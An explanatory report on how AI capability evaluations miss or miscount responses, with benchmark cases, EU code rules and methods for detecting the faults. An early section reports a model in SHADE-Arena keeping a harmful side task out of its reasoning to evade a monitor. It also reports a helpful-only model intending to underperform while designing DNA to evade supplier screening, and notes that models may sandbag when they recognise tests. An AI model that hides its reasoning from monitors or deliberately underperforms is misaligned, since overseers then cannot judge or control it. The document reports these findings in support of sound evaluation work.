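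The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench measures progress, in 16 steps, towards a working attack on the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average and the older Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so a tester with access only to Fable 5 would have learned very little about the underlying model. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, but this depends on the filters holding, and Anthropic describes breaking them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

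Even with its safeguards removed, the helpful-only model sometimes hesitated. Anthropic had another Claude model read 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the nine that it flagged above a set level. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then did the task. In two, it was designing DNA to evade suppliers' screening, and its reasoning showed an intention not to try too hard.

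In the main results of that screening test, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for only 2 of 10 pathogens, whereas even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten. Some of that shortfall could reflect reluctance. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was probably small, because the reluctance didn't clearly lead to worse work and the most important evidence came from other tests. It also treated Mythos 5 as able to help people make known biological weapons, so it didn't use the low result to justify weaker protections.

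A low score on another biology test came partly from how the model wrote. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic didn't interpret this as a real loss of ability. It also disclosed that errors in tool calls had affected its earlier biological tests of Opus 4.8 for weapons-related abilities. It hadn't noticed the errors at the time, though correcting them changed the scores only slightly.

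Prompting made a larger difference in SHADE-Arena, where an agent has to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic then used an automated search to find a better prompt, which made the model keep the side task out of its reasoning and raised the success rate to 9.2%. Anthropic concluded that the near-zero result had understated the model's ability, although the improved rate still didn't clearly exceed what Mythos Preview managed without an optimized prompt.

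Anthropic's most important negative finding is that Mythos 5 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. This finding rests mostly on weaknesses that experts observed, such as poor judgment and a lack of original ideas. These observations are stronger evidence than scores of zero because the experts saw what the model did. Anthropic still calls the conclusion much less clear than for earlier models. It also didn't directly compare the helpful-only version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

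### A workday of elicitation

Outside evaluators often have less time and poorer access. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, published a preliminary evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and estimated each one's time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time. METR concluded that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

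METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models, and warned that a different scaffold might work much better. It allowed 8 million tokens per run for the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 million for the others. A preliminary analysis suggested that more tokens would have made little difference, except for Qwen2.5-72B, which METR had trouble running with a larger budget because the hosting service was unreliable.

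Qwen2.5-72B's estimated time horizon was 5.2 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 10.8 minutes. The interval doesn't measure how much the model might have gained from more tokens or a better scaffold. The result describes what the model did under METR's conditions, but it doesn't rule out a longer horizon with a reliable service. Models can also underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, and METR notes that its setup wasn't robust against this.

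### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for seldom explaining why their results show that a model is safe, even when the model does as well as human experts. The companies also do too little to bring out a model's full abilities. For instance, they withhold useful tools or fail to correct a model that gives up early or formats its answer wrongly. Real users can fix these problems, so the tests underestimate what the models can do for them.

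On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when its developer, Anthropic, tested it and 0.51 when METR did. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the score differed far more between evaluators than between models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

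The most extreme example comes from Meta's cybersecurity tests. Barnett and Thiergart report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several, so the first score reflected a poor scaffold. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but argues that Meta had no good grounds for ruling out danger.

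Stein-Perlman chose these examples to illustrate the problem and says the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that serious under-elicitation happens, but not how often. No commenter on the post identified themselves as responding for a company. Anthropic had already noted in its report that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but hadn't explained why.

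Tests can also overstate danger. Anthropic's 2026 report argues that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined test tasks, and that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes considerable expertise. This is a good reason to require a high score before calling a model dangerous, but it doesn't make a score from a weak scaffold reliable, because nobody knows whether the test overstates the danger by as much as the scaffold understates it.

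### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act addresses some of these problems in law. Its Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), or show it in another way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

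The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match what relevant attackers could get from the model and test it with scaffolds and tools like those real products will use. Evaluators must have enough computing power, engineering support and time, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards, including a helpful-only version if one exists. The code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks.

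The chapter covers unregistered attempts, though not quite by that name. Companies must fund the work of inspecting results and fixing software bugs or refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". They must separately test how well their safeguards hold up under attack. These duties together nearly match the two sets of tests that Bowen and colleagues want. But the appendix on evaluations sets no minimum number of valid attempts and no maximum number of lost ones, so a company could follow the appendix's elicitation rules and still report a limit of 3% from 20 usable trials.

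It is hard to tell from public reports how thoroughly companies try to elicit dangerous capabilities from their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported in late 2025 with the code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as extra attempts, tools and scaffolds, though OpenAI didn't say in which tests it had used scaffolds, special prompts or model versions with extra training. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned". These five companies may have done more than they reported, but readers can't use their negative findings without knowing how hard they tried to elicit the capability. Of the five, the Commission's page lists only xAI as having signed the safety chapter.

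A falsely low score could also reduce a company's duties under the code. A model doesn't need independent outside evaluation for a risk if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks. If a filter or faulty extractor lowers the new model's score, the company may skip the outside tests that could have revealed the fault. The code rules out the exemption if there are other reasons to expect more risk. It also requires a safety margin for measurement errors, but a margin for ordinary errors won't cover a fault like the one that put Fable 5 in 94th place on a science test.

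## How should a response that was never measured be counted?

An evaluator who knows that a test failed to measure some responses still has to decide whether and how to count them. The decision can change the score severalfold. In September 2026, Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks.

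The score was 22.90% with this help and 10.69% if every assisted task counted as a failure. Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes. Fable 5.1 therefore worked alone on 67 tasks, succeeding on 28 and failing on 39. The 195 assisted tasks produced 32 successes and 163 failures. An evaluator can turn these counts into very different results:

| Treatment of the 195 assisted tasks | Result | Question it answers |
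|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 28/262 = 10.7% | How much of the test does Fable 5.1 complete by itself, with its filters on? |
| Accept the fallback's work | 60/262 = 22.9% | How much does a customer with a fallback get done? |
| Leave them out | 28/67 = 41.8% | How well does Fable 5.1 do on the tasks it completes without a fallback? |
| Retry them | Needs new runs | What does the model answer when nothing interrupts it? |
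| Report them separately | 28 right, 39 wrong, 195 assisted | What happened in each attempt? |
| Give bounds | 10.7% to 85.1% | What could Fable 5.1 have scored if it had done every task itself? |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so the right choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that hasn't turned on a fallback should expect close to 10.7%, because a blocked request would end the task. For a researcher who wants to know what the model itself can do, only the bounds answer the question directly, and they are very wide.

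Retrying is the best treatment when it works, because it produces the missing measurement. But it rarely helps with refusals, and it would probably have recovered few of these 195 tasks.

Vals AI ranks Fable 5.1 tenth of 37 models on SRE Bench, using its score with fallback. The same results page appears to use the stricter rule for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where it lists 5.83% instead of the 6.67% Fable 5.1 reached with fallback. Readers can't assume that two scores on one page follow the same rule.

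### Counting missing answers as wrong

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on questions from Japan's national licensing exams for 11 health professions, including medicine, nursing and pharmacy. They counted refusals, unreadable replies, system errors and missing outputs as wrong answers, so every model was scored on the same questions. They removed 93 questions for which the health ministry had published no usable answer, but this doesn't favour any model because the questions were removed for all of them.

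A fixed denominator counts every question, answered or not, so a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. But a dropped connection then lowers the score as much as a wrong answer about medicine. A fixed denominator can also distort a comparison between two versions of a test if answers go missing mainly in one of them.

JMed48k includes such a comparison. Of its 12,484 scored questions, 2,579 come with images, such as X-rays and charts. To find out how much the models rely on the images, Xun and colleagues asked each of these questions again without them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. GPT-5 did this on 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 20.3%. The benefit of the images, meaning accuracy with them minus accuracy without them, depends on how these refusals count:

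| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Leave them out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Estimate the missing answers | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

If refusals count as wrong, the smaller model appears to gain slightly more from the images. Under both alternatives, GPT-5 gains more.

The estimates come from asking again. Xun and colleagues put 746 refused questions to the models a second time and told them to guess. Among the questions they then answered, GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, a little above the 20% or so that random choice would give. The researchers then gave each refusal that much credit. For GPT-5 mini, this raises accuracy without images from 49.2% to

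49.2 + 0.203 × 24.5 = 54.2%

With images the model scored 72.3%, so the benefit is 18.1 points.

Xun and colleagues think both alternatives represent the models' use of images better than the strict rule does. This is convincing for the estimate, but leaving the refusals out is harder to defend. The 23.1 points in the strict row are an average over the 79.7% of questions that GPT-5 mini answered without images, where the benefit was 12.2 points, and the 20.3% that it refused. The benefit on the refused questions must therefore have been

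(23.1 − 0.797 × 12.2) / 0.203 ≈ 66 points

Refusals get no credit under the strict rule, so GPT-5 mini must have answered about 66% of the refused questions correctly when it had the images. It got about 25% of them right when it guessed without the images. The images therefore raised its accuracy by about 41 points on the refused questions and 12 points on the rest, so leaving out the refusals removes the questions on which the images helped most.

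The extra guesses took little effort to collect and removed most of the uncertainty. Xun and colleagues could collect them only because they had recorded which empty answers were refusals. Google's Gemma 4 31B also refused some questions without images, but the researchers hadn't estimated how often it did so across the whole set, so they could report its result only under the strict rule.

### Leaving missing answers out

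*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) instead leaves failed calls and unreadable replies out of every score and reports them under separate headings. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote its 142 questions about rules that the country's doctors must follow, such as which medicines the state subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Epstein put every question to 28 models twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule, for a total of 7,952 attempts.

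The test's design gives a good reason not to count lost replies as wrong. If a model is wrong unaided but right when given the rule, it probably failed to recall the rule. If it is wrong both times, Epstein calls it a reasoning failure. Counting a lost reply as wrong could therefore make a recall failure look like a reasoning failure.

Counting unmeasured answers as wrong would have had a large effect on one question, which asks how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key and the rule given to the models were both out of date. Epstein corrected the key, regraded the unaided answers and marked all 28 answers given with the old rule as unmeasured. Eighteen models had been right unaided. If their unmeasured answers counted as wrong, the correct rule would appear to have misled all 18, although none of them had been shown it. The number of such cases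 in the whole study would rise from 26 to 44.

Only ten other attempts are missing. Three timed out, the provider rejected one, and six produced unreadable replies. Epstein didn't retry those six, because unreadable output is part of how a model behaves. In two of those replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an answer and then a corrected answer. Retrying until a reply is readable would hide this behaviour and give more chances to models that produce more unreadable replies.

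Epstein also checked the other rule, counting the unreadable replies as wrong, which would lower Claude Fable 5's unaided accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0% and Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty of a test this size, since Fable 5's 95% confidence interval runs from 74.9% to 87.8%.

A model that says it doesn't know has given a measurable answer, so Epstein keeps it in the denominator as a separate outcome. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they decline. Kimi K2.6 was right 61.8% of the time, wrong 23.5% and declined to answer 14.7%, while Mistral Large was right 59.6% of the time, wrong 40.4% and never declined. A product can pass a question to a person when the model declines it, but not when the model confidently gives a wrong answer. Counting declines as errors would make the two models look almost equally risky.

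When too many answers were missing, Epstein published no score. The provider rejected all 284 requests to Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein judged that a score from the other replies would be based on a biased subset. There is no obvious threshold for how many missing answers are too many. Epstein's software does not give the study's main verdict if even one attempt is unmeasured, so Epstein applied the rule by hand.

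How missing answers are counted matters even less in Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same questions to seven AI systems through chat websites and through the APIs that other programs use, and could extract an answer from 99.9% of the replies. Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the APIs. Counting the other 0.1% of replies as wrong instead of dropping them can change an overall average by only about 0.1 points, so this choice can't explain the gap.

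The unreadable replies could still matter for one system on one benchmark if most of them came from that pairing. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by using the same extraction method for both interfaces. They also checked the extractor's output by hand on the lowest-scoring run of each combination of system, benchmark and interface.

### How two answers became a perfect score

Exclusion is much riskier when most answers are missing. CTI-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, includes a task in which the model reads a description of a software flaw and gives the standard code for its type. Gemma-4 answered 1,000 of these questions, but the extractor found a code in only two replies. Some of the others were empty, and some repeated a meaningless number over and over. Both readable answers were right, and CTI-Bench's scorer leaves out unreadable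 ones:

| Treatment of the 998 unreadable replies | Gemma-4's score | Rank among ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100.0% | 1st |
| Count them as wrong | 0.2% | 10th |
| Generate new replies with the common harness | 70.9% | 5th |

Two correct answers out of two are very weak evidence of high accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 16% to 100%. The published score of 100.0% looks precise only because it's reported without the number of answers behind it.

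Unlike this case, the rest of the audit supports excluding unreadable answers rather than counting them as wrong. Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task where the two rules differ by more than 5 points. In all 19, the score without the unreadable answers was closer to the model's later score with the common harness. The median difference from that later score was 3.3 points when unreadable answers were excluded and 49.6 points when they counted as wrong.

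The common harness also changed the prompts and the grading, so it didn't simply recover the lost answers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because most of these models had trouble with the format and not the subject, so their readable answers were often fairly typical of the rest. But exclusion was more than 20 points off in seven cases. In six of those, it gave a lower score than the model later got, so exclusion doesn't always inflate a model's score.

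Berriche and colleagues keep every question in the denominator and report the share of invalid responses separately. They acknowledge that excluding invalid responses is also defensible. The strongest argument for their choice is that exclusion rewards a model, or its developer, for leaving out answers.

ConditionalQA tests whether models can answer questions from policy documents and state any conditions on the answers. Its official scorer skips every question for which it finds no prediction. Xiao and Cai gave the scorer a file with the correct answers to all 285 questions, and the file scored 100%. Replacing one answer with a wrong one lowered the score to 284/285, but deleting that answer instead left the score at 100%. A developer could therefore improve a model's result by deleting the answers most likely to be wrong.

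The fault also affected an honest test. Xiao and Cai required answers in JSON, and two of their three models sometimes produced output that left no prediction in the file:

| Model | Missing answers, of 285 | Score without them | Score if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.0% | 47.2% |

Xiao and Cai's revised scorer gives a missing prediction zero. It still accepts an empty list of answers, which can earn full credit, because models return one to indicate that the document doesn't answer the question. Gemma is almost level with Haiku under the official rule but last under the revised one. Eight complete sets of predictions that other researchers had published for this benchmark score the same under both rules.

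### Bounds that assume nothing

Whether an evaluator counts missing answers as wrong or leaves them out, the score depends on a guess about them. From the late 1980s onwards, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to avoid guessing in problems such as surveys where some people don't respond. He calculated the lowest and highest results that the available data allow.

For a test score, this takes two lines. As before, let r be the share of attempts that the test measured and a the accuracy on those. The accuracy on the missing attempts, b, can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting these two values into the formula r × a + (1 − r) × b gives

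lowest possible score = r × a

highest possible score = r × a + (1 − r)

The lowest and highest possible scores differ by 1 − r, the share of missing attempts. On SRE Bench, the share of attempts measured, r, is 67/262, and the success rate on those attempts, a, is 28/67. If Fable 5.1 would have failed all 195 assisted tasks, its score is 28/262, or 10.7%. If it would have succeeded on all of them, its score is 223/262, or 85.1%.

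The 74-point range correctly reflects how little we can learn from the test about Fable 5.1 without its filters. The 41.8% from the 67 unassisted tasks has a narrower 95% confidence interval, from 31% to 54%, but that interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling tasks like those 67. Running thousands more tasks would narrow the interval, but the 74-point range would stay just as wide if three quarters of the new tasks also needed a fallback.

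The 67 tasks aren't a fair sample, because the filters react to what a task contains. In Rubin's terms, the other results are missing not at random. The success rate was 41.8% on the unassisted tasks but only 16.4% (32 of 195) on the assisted ones, possibly because the assisted tasks were harder. But the fallback models may also be weaker at this work, or the switch between models may have damaged the attempts. An evaluator could check by running one of the fallback models alone on all 262 tasks. If it also did much better on the 67 than on the 195, the 67 would probably be easier.

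Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions, as Manski did in his own work. If Fable 5.1 alone would have succeeded on at least as many of the assisted tasks as it and the fallback models did together, the lowest possible score rises to 60/262, or 22.9%. If we also assume that it would have done no better on the assisted tasks than on the others, the highest possible score falls to 41.8%.

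The range from 22.9% to 41.8% is much more useful, and both assumptions are plausible. Fable 5.1 is generally the stronger model, and the low success rate on the assisted tasks suggests that those tasks weren't easier. But either assumption could be wrong. For example, the filters might have blocked mostly security tasks that Fable 5.1 is very good at. Stating the assumptions lets a reader who rejects one of them go back to the wider range.

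Bounds on a score are often narrow enough to use without further assumptions. Two of Claude Fable 5's 137 unaided answers in AusClinBench were unreadable, so its accuracy on the full set must lie between 81.0% and 82.5%, and the rule for counting the unreadable answers hardly matters.

They can also show which comparisons survive the missing data. In Xiao and Cai's test, Luna's score lies between 47.9% and 56.4%, so Haiku's 58.6% is higher whatever Luna's missing answers would have been. Gemma's score lies between 47.2% and 65.8%, which means that it could be first or last. Either single-number rule would have given Gemma a definite place. (The lead over Luna could still be due to chance, because bounds account only for missing answers and not for the choice of questions.)

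### What to report

A reader can check most of these problems with a small amount of information:

- The number of attempts with each outcome, with refusals, unreadable replies and technical failures listed separately.
- The rule that the evaluator used for each of these outcomes.
- The score under at least one other rule, preferably the one that changes the result most.

Of the eight benchmarks whose documentation Berriche and colleagues examined, only MMLU-CS specified which answers belong in the denominator. They recommend publishing this rule separately for each task, because it can vary within one benchmark. AthenaBench's scorer keeps every question in the denominator on five of its tasks, but drops unreadable answers on the sixth, which asks for a code describing how severe a software flaw is. Gemma-4 scored 85.4% on that task, but its score fell to 0.0% when Berriche and colleagues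 kept the unreadable answers and gave each the largest possible error.

The extra score takes little extra work if the evaluator has stored the original replies, since they only need to be re-scored. The main objection is that people want a ranking, which requires one number for each model. An evaluator can still produce a ranking by choosing the rule for counting unmeasured responses before seeing the results. On the CTI-Bench task, someone who chose the rule afterwards could have ranked Gemma-4 first or last without changing any replies.

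Vals AI nearly meets this standard for SRE Bench in one sentence, which gives the total number of tasks, the number with a fallback, and the score under two rules. Readers can calculate all the counts used here from those figures. Vals AI doesn't report how many assisted tasks Fable 5.1 had already done useful work on before the switch, which would show how much of the credit for the 32 assisted successes belongs to Fable 5.1.

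## How can an evaluator find out that a score is missing data?

An evaluator has to notice that answers are missing before deciding how to count them. Some checks need only the score file and a few minutes, while others require thousands of new replies or days of reading. The quick checks are worth running first because they catch many of the largest faults.

### Counts and impossible scores

An evaluator can first count each model's right, wrong, empty and unreadable replies separately. With only a final score, the evaluator can still use simple probability to find some faults.

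Foundation-Sec's score of 1.0% on CyberMetric, for example, means 5 right answers to 500 questions. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and picked letters at random would get about 125 right, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 9.7

A score of 5 is more than 12 standard deviations below the 125 expected from guessing, so ignorance can't explain it. A model that answered every question would have to know most of the right answers to avoid so many of them.

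The calculation is less decisive for Primus-Nemotron, which got 96 right on the same test, three standard deviations below 125. But the number of empty replies makes the fault obvious. Berriche and colleagues report that 401 of its replies were empty, so it got 96 of the other 99 right.

A faulty extractor can also produce a score that looks like guessing. GPT-OSS scored between 24.5% and 26.5% on each of the five tasks under one of RedSage-Bench's three extraction rules. In the common harness, it scored between 80.5% and 90.2%. The extractor had probably picked up letters that weren't the model's answers. The other two rules both gave 0.1%, which was the warning sign in this case.

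Comparing a score with chance doesn't help with open-ended questions, where a model can score zero because it can't answer any of them. It also doesn't detect moderate data loss, which leaves a strong model with an ordinary-looking score.

A suspiciously good result can be a sign of missing data. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how often two small models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. A judge labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first trial, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results file contained 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR ones. The model's initial accuracy came out at 100%. A model that small can't answer every trivia question, and the researchers had already read replies in which it settled on a wrong answer.

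The fault was in the program that read the judge's verdicts. It searched for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains those letters, so it recorded every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil changed the program to match whole words and test for "INCORRECT" first. They had stored the models' replies, so they only had to grade them again, which takes minutes. Without the fix, they would have missed the behaviour they were studying. In the main experiment, Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases.

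The count of exactly zero revealed this fault. If the parser had misread only a tenth of the wrong verdicts, the total would have looked plausible.

### Comparisons with similar models

A score should be checked for missing data if it is far below the scores of other models of about the same ability, or if a large model scores below a smaller one from the same family. This comparison requires no new measurements if the other scores already exist, but a gap is only a reason to investigate.

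*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests comparing a model's results on easy and hard tasks. If the model solves hard tasks but fails much easier ones, something other than difficulty may have caused the failures.

Comparing models' answers can also point to individual questions that may be faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a single average score summarizes a model's performance well. If so, statistics on how models answer each question should fall within a predictable range. Their method flags questions outside that range, such as one that strong models miss more often than weak ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts found real problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

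A simpler rule can do much worse. Berriche and colleagues flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. An automated verifier checked 998 of these questions against security sources and found that the key was right in 65.4% of them, so in most cases the models that agreed had made the same mistake.

### Scoring the same replies twice

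An evaluator can also re-score stored replies with a second extractor. The MedVision benchmark does this routinely, as its *LLM-judge output parsing* explains. Models in MedVision measure tumours, angles and distances in medical images, or locate objects in them. The original extractor accepts an answer only between two specified tags, while the second, based on Google's Gemma 4 31B, searches the whole reply. MedVision publishes a report for each extractor.

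| Task | Replies from 18 models | Answer found by the strict extractor | Answer found with the second extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision reports that Llama-3.2-11B's success rate on the tumour task rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. These rates match the shares of replies that the extractors could read, and they don't show whether the measurements were accurate.

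Several rules keep the second extractor from inventing answers, which the extractors in an earlier section sometimes did. It never sees the image or the right answer. It has to quote the sentence that contains the model's answer, and the software then finds that sentence in the original reply and reads the number from it. The extractor therefore can't add a number that the model never wrote, but it may still pick one that the model didn't mean as its final answer.

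The second report also separates replies with an answer in the wrong format from replies with no answer. When there is no answer, the model may have refused or reached its output limit, so the evaluator still has to check the generation settings.

The whole sweep takes about 13 hours on two H100 processors. Repeating it can give slightly different results even with the same settings, so MedVision recommends keeping and publishing the second extractor's output.

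### Testing the harness with known answers

Before testing any model, an evaluator can run a correct solution through the harness and see whether it passes. If it fails, the fault must be in the harness, the environment or the solution itself. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can repair programs, uses a stricter check. It runs the tests on the correct program and records which lines they execute, so the benchmark's designers can avoid putting a bug in a line that no test reaches.

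A reference solution usually has the format and function names that the scorer expects, so it will pass even if the scorer rejects every other correct solution. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many tests that reject correct solutions. The evaluator should also try correct answers in several formats, such as "C", "(C)" and "The answer is C."

An evaluator can also test the harness with known failures, such as a wrong answer, an empty reply, a refusal and an error message, and check what it records for each. *Position* (2026) describes the construction of a 3,700-line harness for comparing research agents. Its two main parts were written in different programming languages, and a mismatch between them made the harness record every failed script as a success, which a test with one deliberately broken script would have revealed.

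A few very easy questions can show whether a model's replies are being extracted and scored correctly. If a leading model gets no credit for adding two and two, the evaluator should check the prompt and the extractor. But easy questions need little reasoning and rarely concern dangerous subjects, so they won't reveal an output limit that is too low or a filter that blocks virology questions.

The same idea can make a negative result more believable. Aamir and Bin Adil looked inside their two models for a simple pattern that would predict when the model was about to give in to the user. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best predictions scored only 0.582 and 0.548. They then used the same method on a task that should be easy, detecting whether the user had challenged the model, and it scored 1.000 for both models. Since the method could find a strong pattern where one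 existed, the weak result is unlikely to be due to a faulty method.

### Running a second harness

Running a second harness takes about as much compute as the original test because the model has to answer everything again, but it can catch faults that occur before scoring, such as a confusing prompt or a stop sequence that cuts off the reasoning.

The new score may be lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on SecEval fell from 78.0% to 71.8% in the common harness of Berriche and colleagues. A difference in scores between two harnesses shows that the setup matters, but the evaluator still has to find out which setup is faulty.

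Two harnesses can also agree because they share a fault. If both use the same hosting company or the same output limit, they will lose the same replies. A safety filter run by the model's developer may block the same questions in both.

### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

The quicker checks work best when a fault leaves an empty field or an unusual number. With agents, a failed attempt may run to hundreds of messages and end in a zero that looks like any other, so the evaluator has to look at the transcript.

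In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models made by two anonymous developers. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden string called a flag. The scores looked reasonable, since newer models did better and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

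Researchers read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then measured features such as length and tool use across the whole set. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages. About 30% of the transcripts from the model labelled B4 had around 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

B4 usually entered this apology in the tool for submitting flags. The harness checked it as if it were a flag and returned a message that it was incorrect, and B4 apologised again. B4 used the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A check for missing tool calls would not have caught this loop, because B4 called a tool in nearly every message.

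The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. The effect of refusals on a score depends on how they are distributed across tasks. If B4 refused 30% of attempts at random, it would almost never refuse all ten attempts at one task, so the share of tasks solved at least once might hardly change. But if refusals cluster on certain tasks, those tasks go unmeasured. B4 hardly ran any commands on seven of ten tasks that no model solved, which is a sign that its refusals were clustered.

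Another model, B5, triggered a warning about its developer's usage policy in 31% of its transcripts. Three others, A1, B2 and B3, tended to give up without refusing. After some work, they declared a task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for the user to follow. They wrote much longer messages than the other models, and the long messages tended to appear where tool calls stopped. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn.

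It is harder to decide whether giving up is a failure of measurement. An agent that stops trying is less useful, so a low score is fair. But a different prompt might have kept it going, and the institute didn't test that. The institute also says its data don't show how many more tasks the models would have solved without the refusals and tool problems.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search some transcripts for particular statements. Searching 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, searching all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, but the actual cost would probably be lower because failed attempts are the longest.

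### Can a language model find the faults?

Dubois and colleagues explain how to build a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a particular problem. In their example, agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. Some agents had refused to carry out steps they described as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them differently, so the researchers built a scanner that uses a language model.

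Their scanner sorts transcripts into four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without an open refusal, and refusal throughout. It reads whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers had to clarify its instructions because it sometimes tried to continue the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript.

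Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before they began scanning. This is sensible for studying behaviour, but those runs may be the missing data an evaluator is looking for, so the evaluator needs to count them before anyone removes them.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues built such scanners for four kinds of flaw and measured how well they work. Two of these flaws, tool failure and answer format ambiguity, can cause a capable agent to fail. Tool failures include missing programs, broken services and badly configured environments. An answer format is ambiguous when the task leaves out something the scorer requires, such as the units or the number of decimal places. The other two scanners look for tasks that an agent can pass by finding the answer or guessing it.

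Human reviewers rated the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a clear violation. These are the results for the first two kinds:

| Flaw | Scanner | Real flaws it flagged | Sound transcripts it left alone | Flags that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 16% |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 12% |
| Tool failure | Either | 78% | 83% | 15% |
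| Ambiguous format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 37% |
| Ambiguous format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 31% |
| Ambiguous format | Either | 61% | 87% | 30% |

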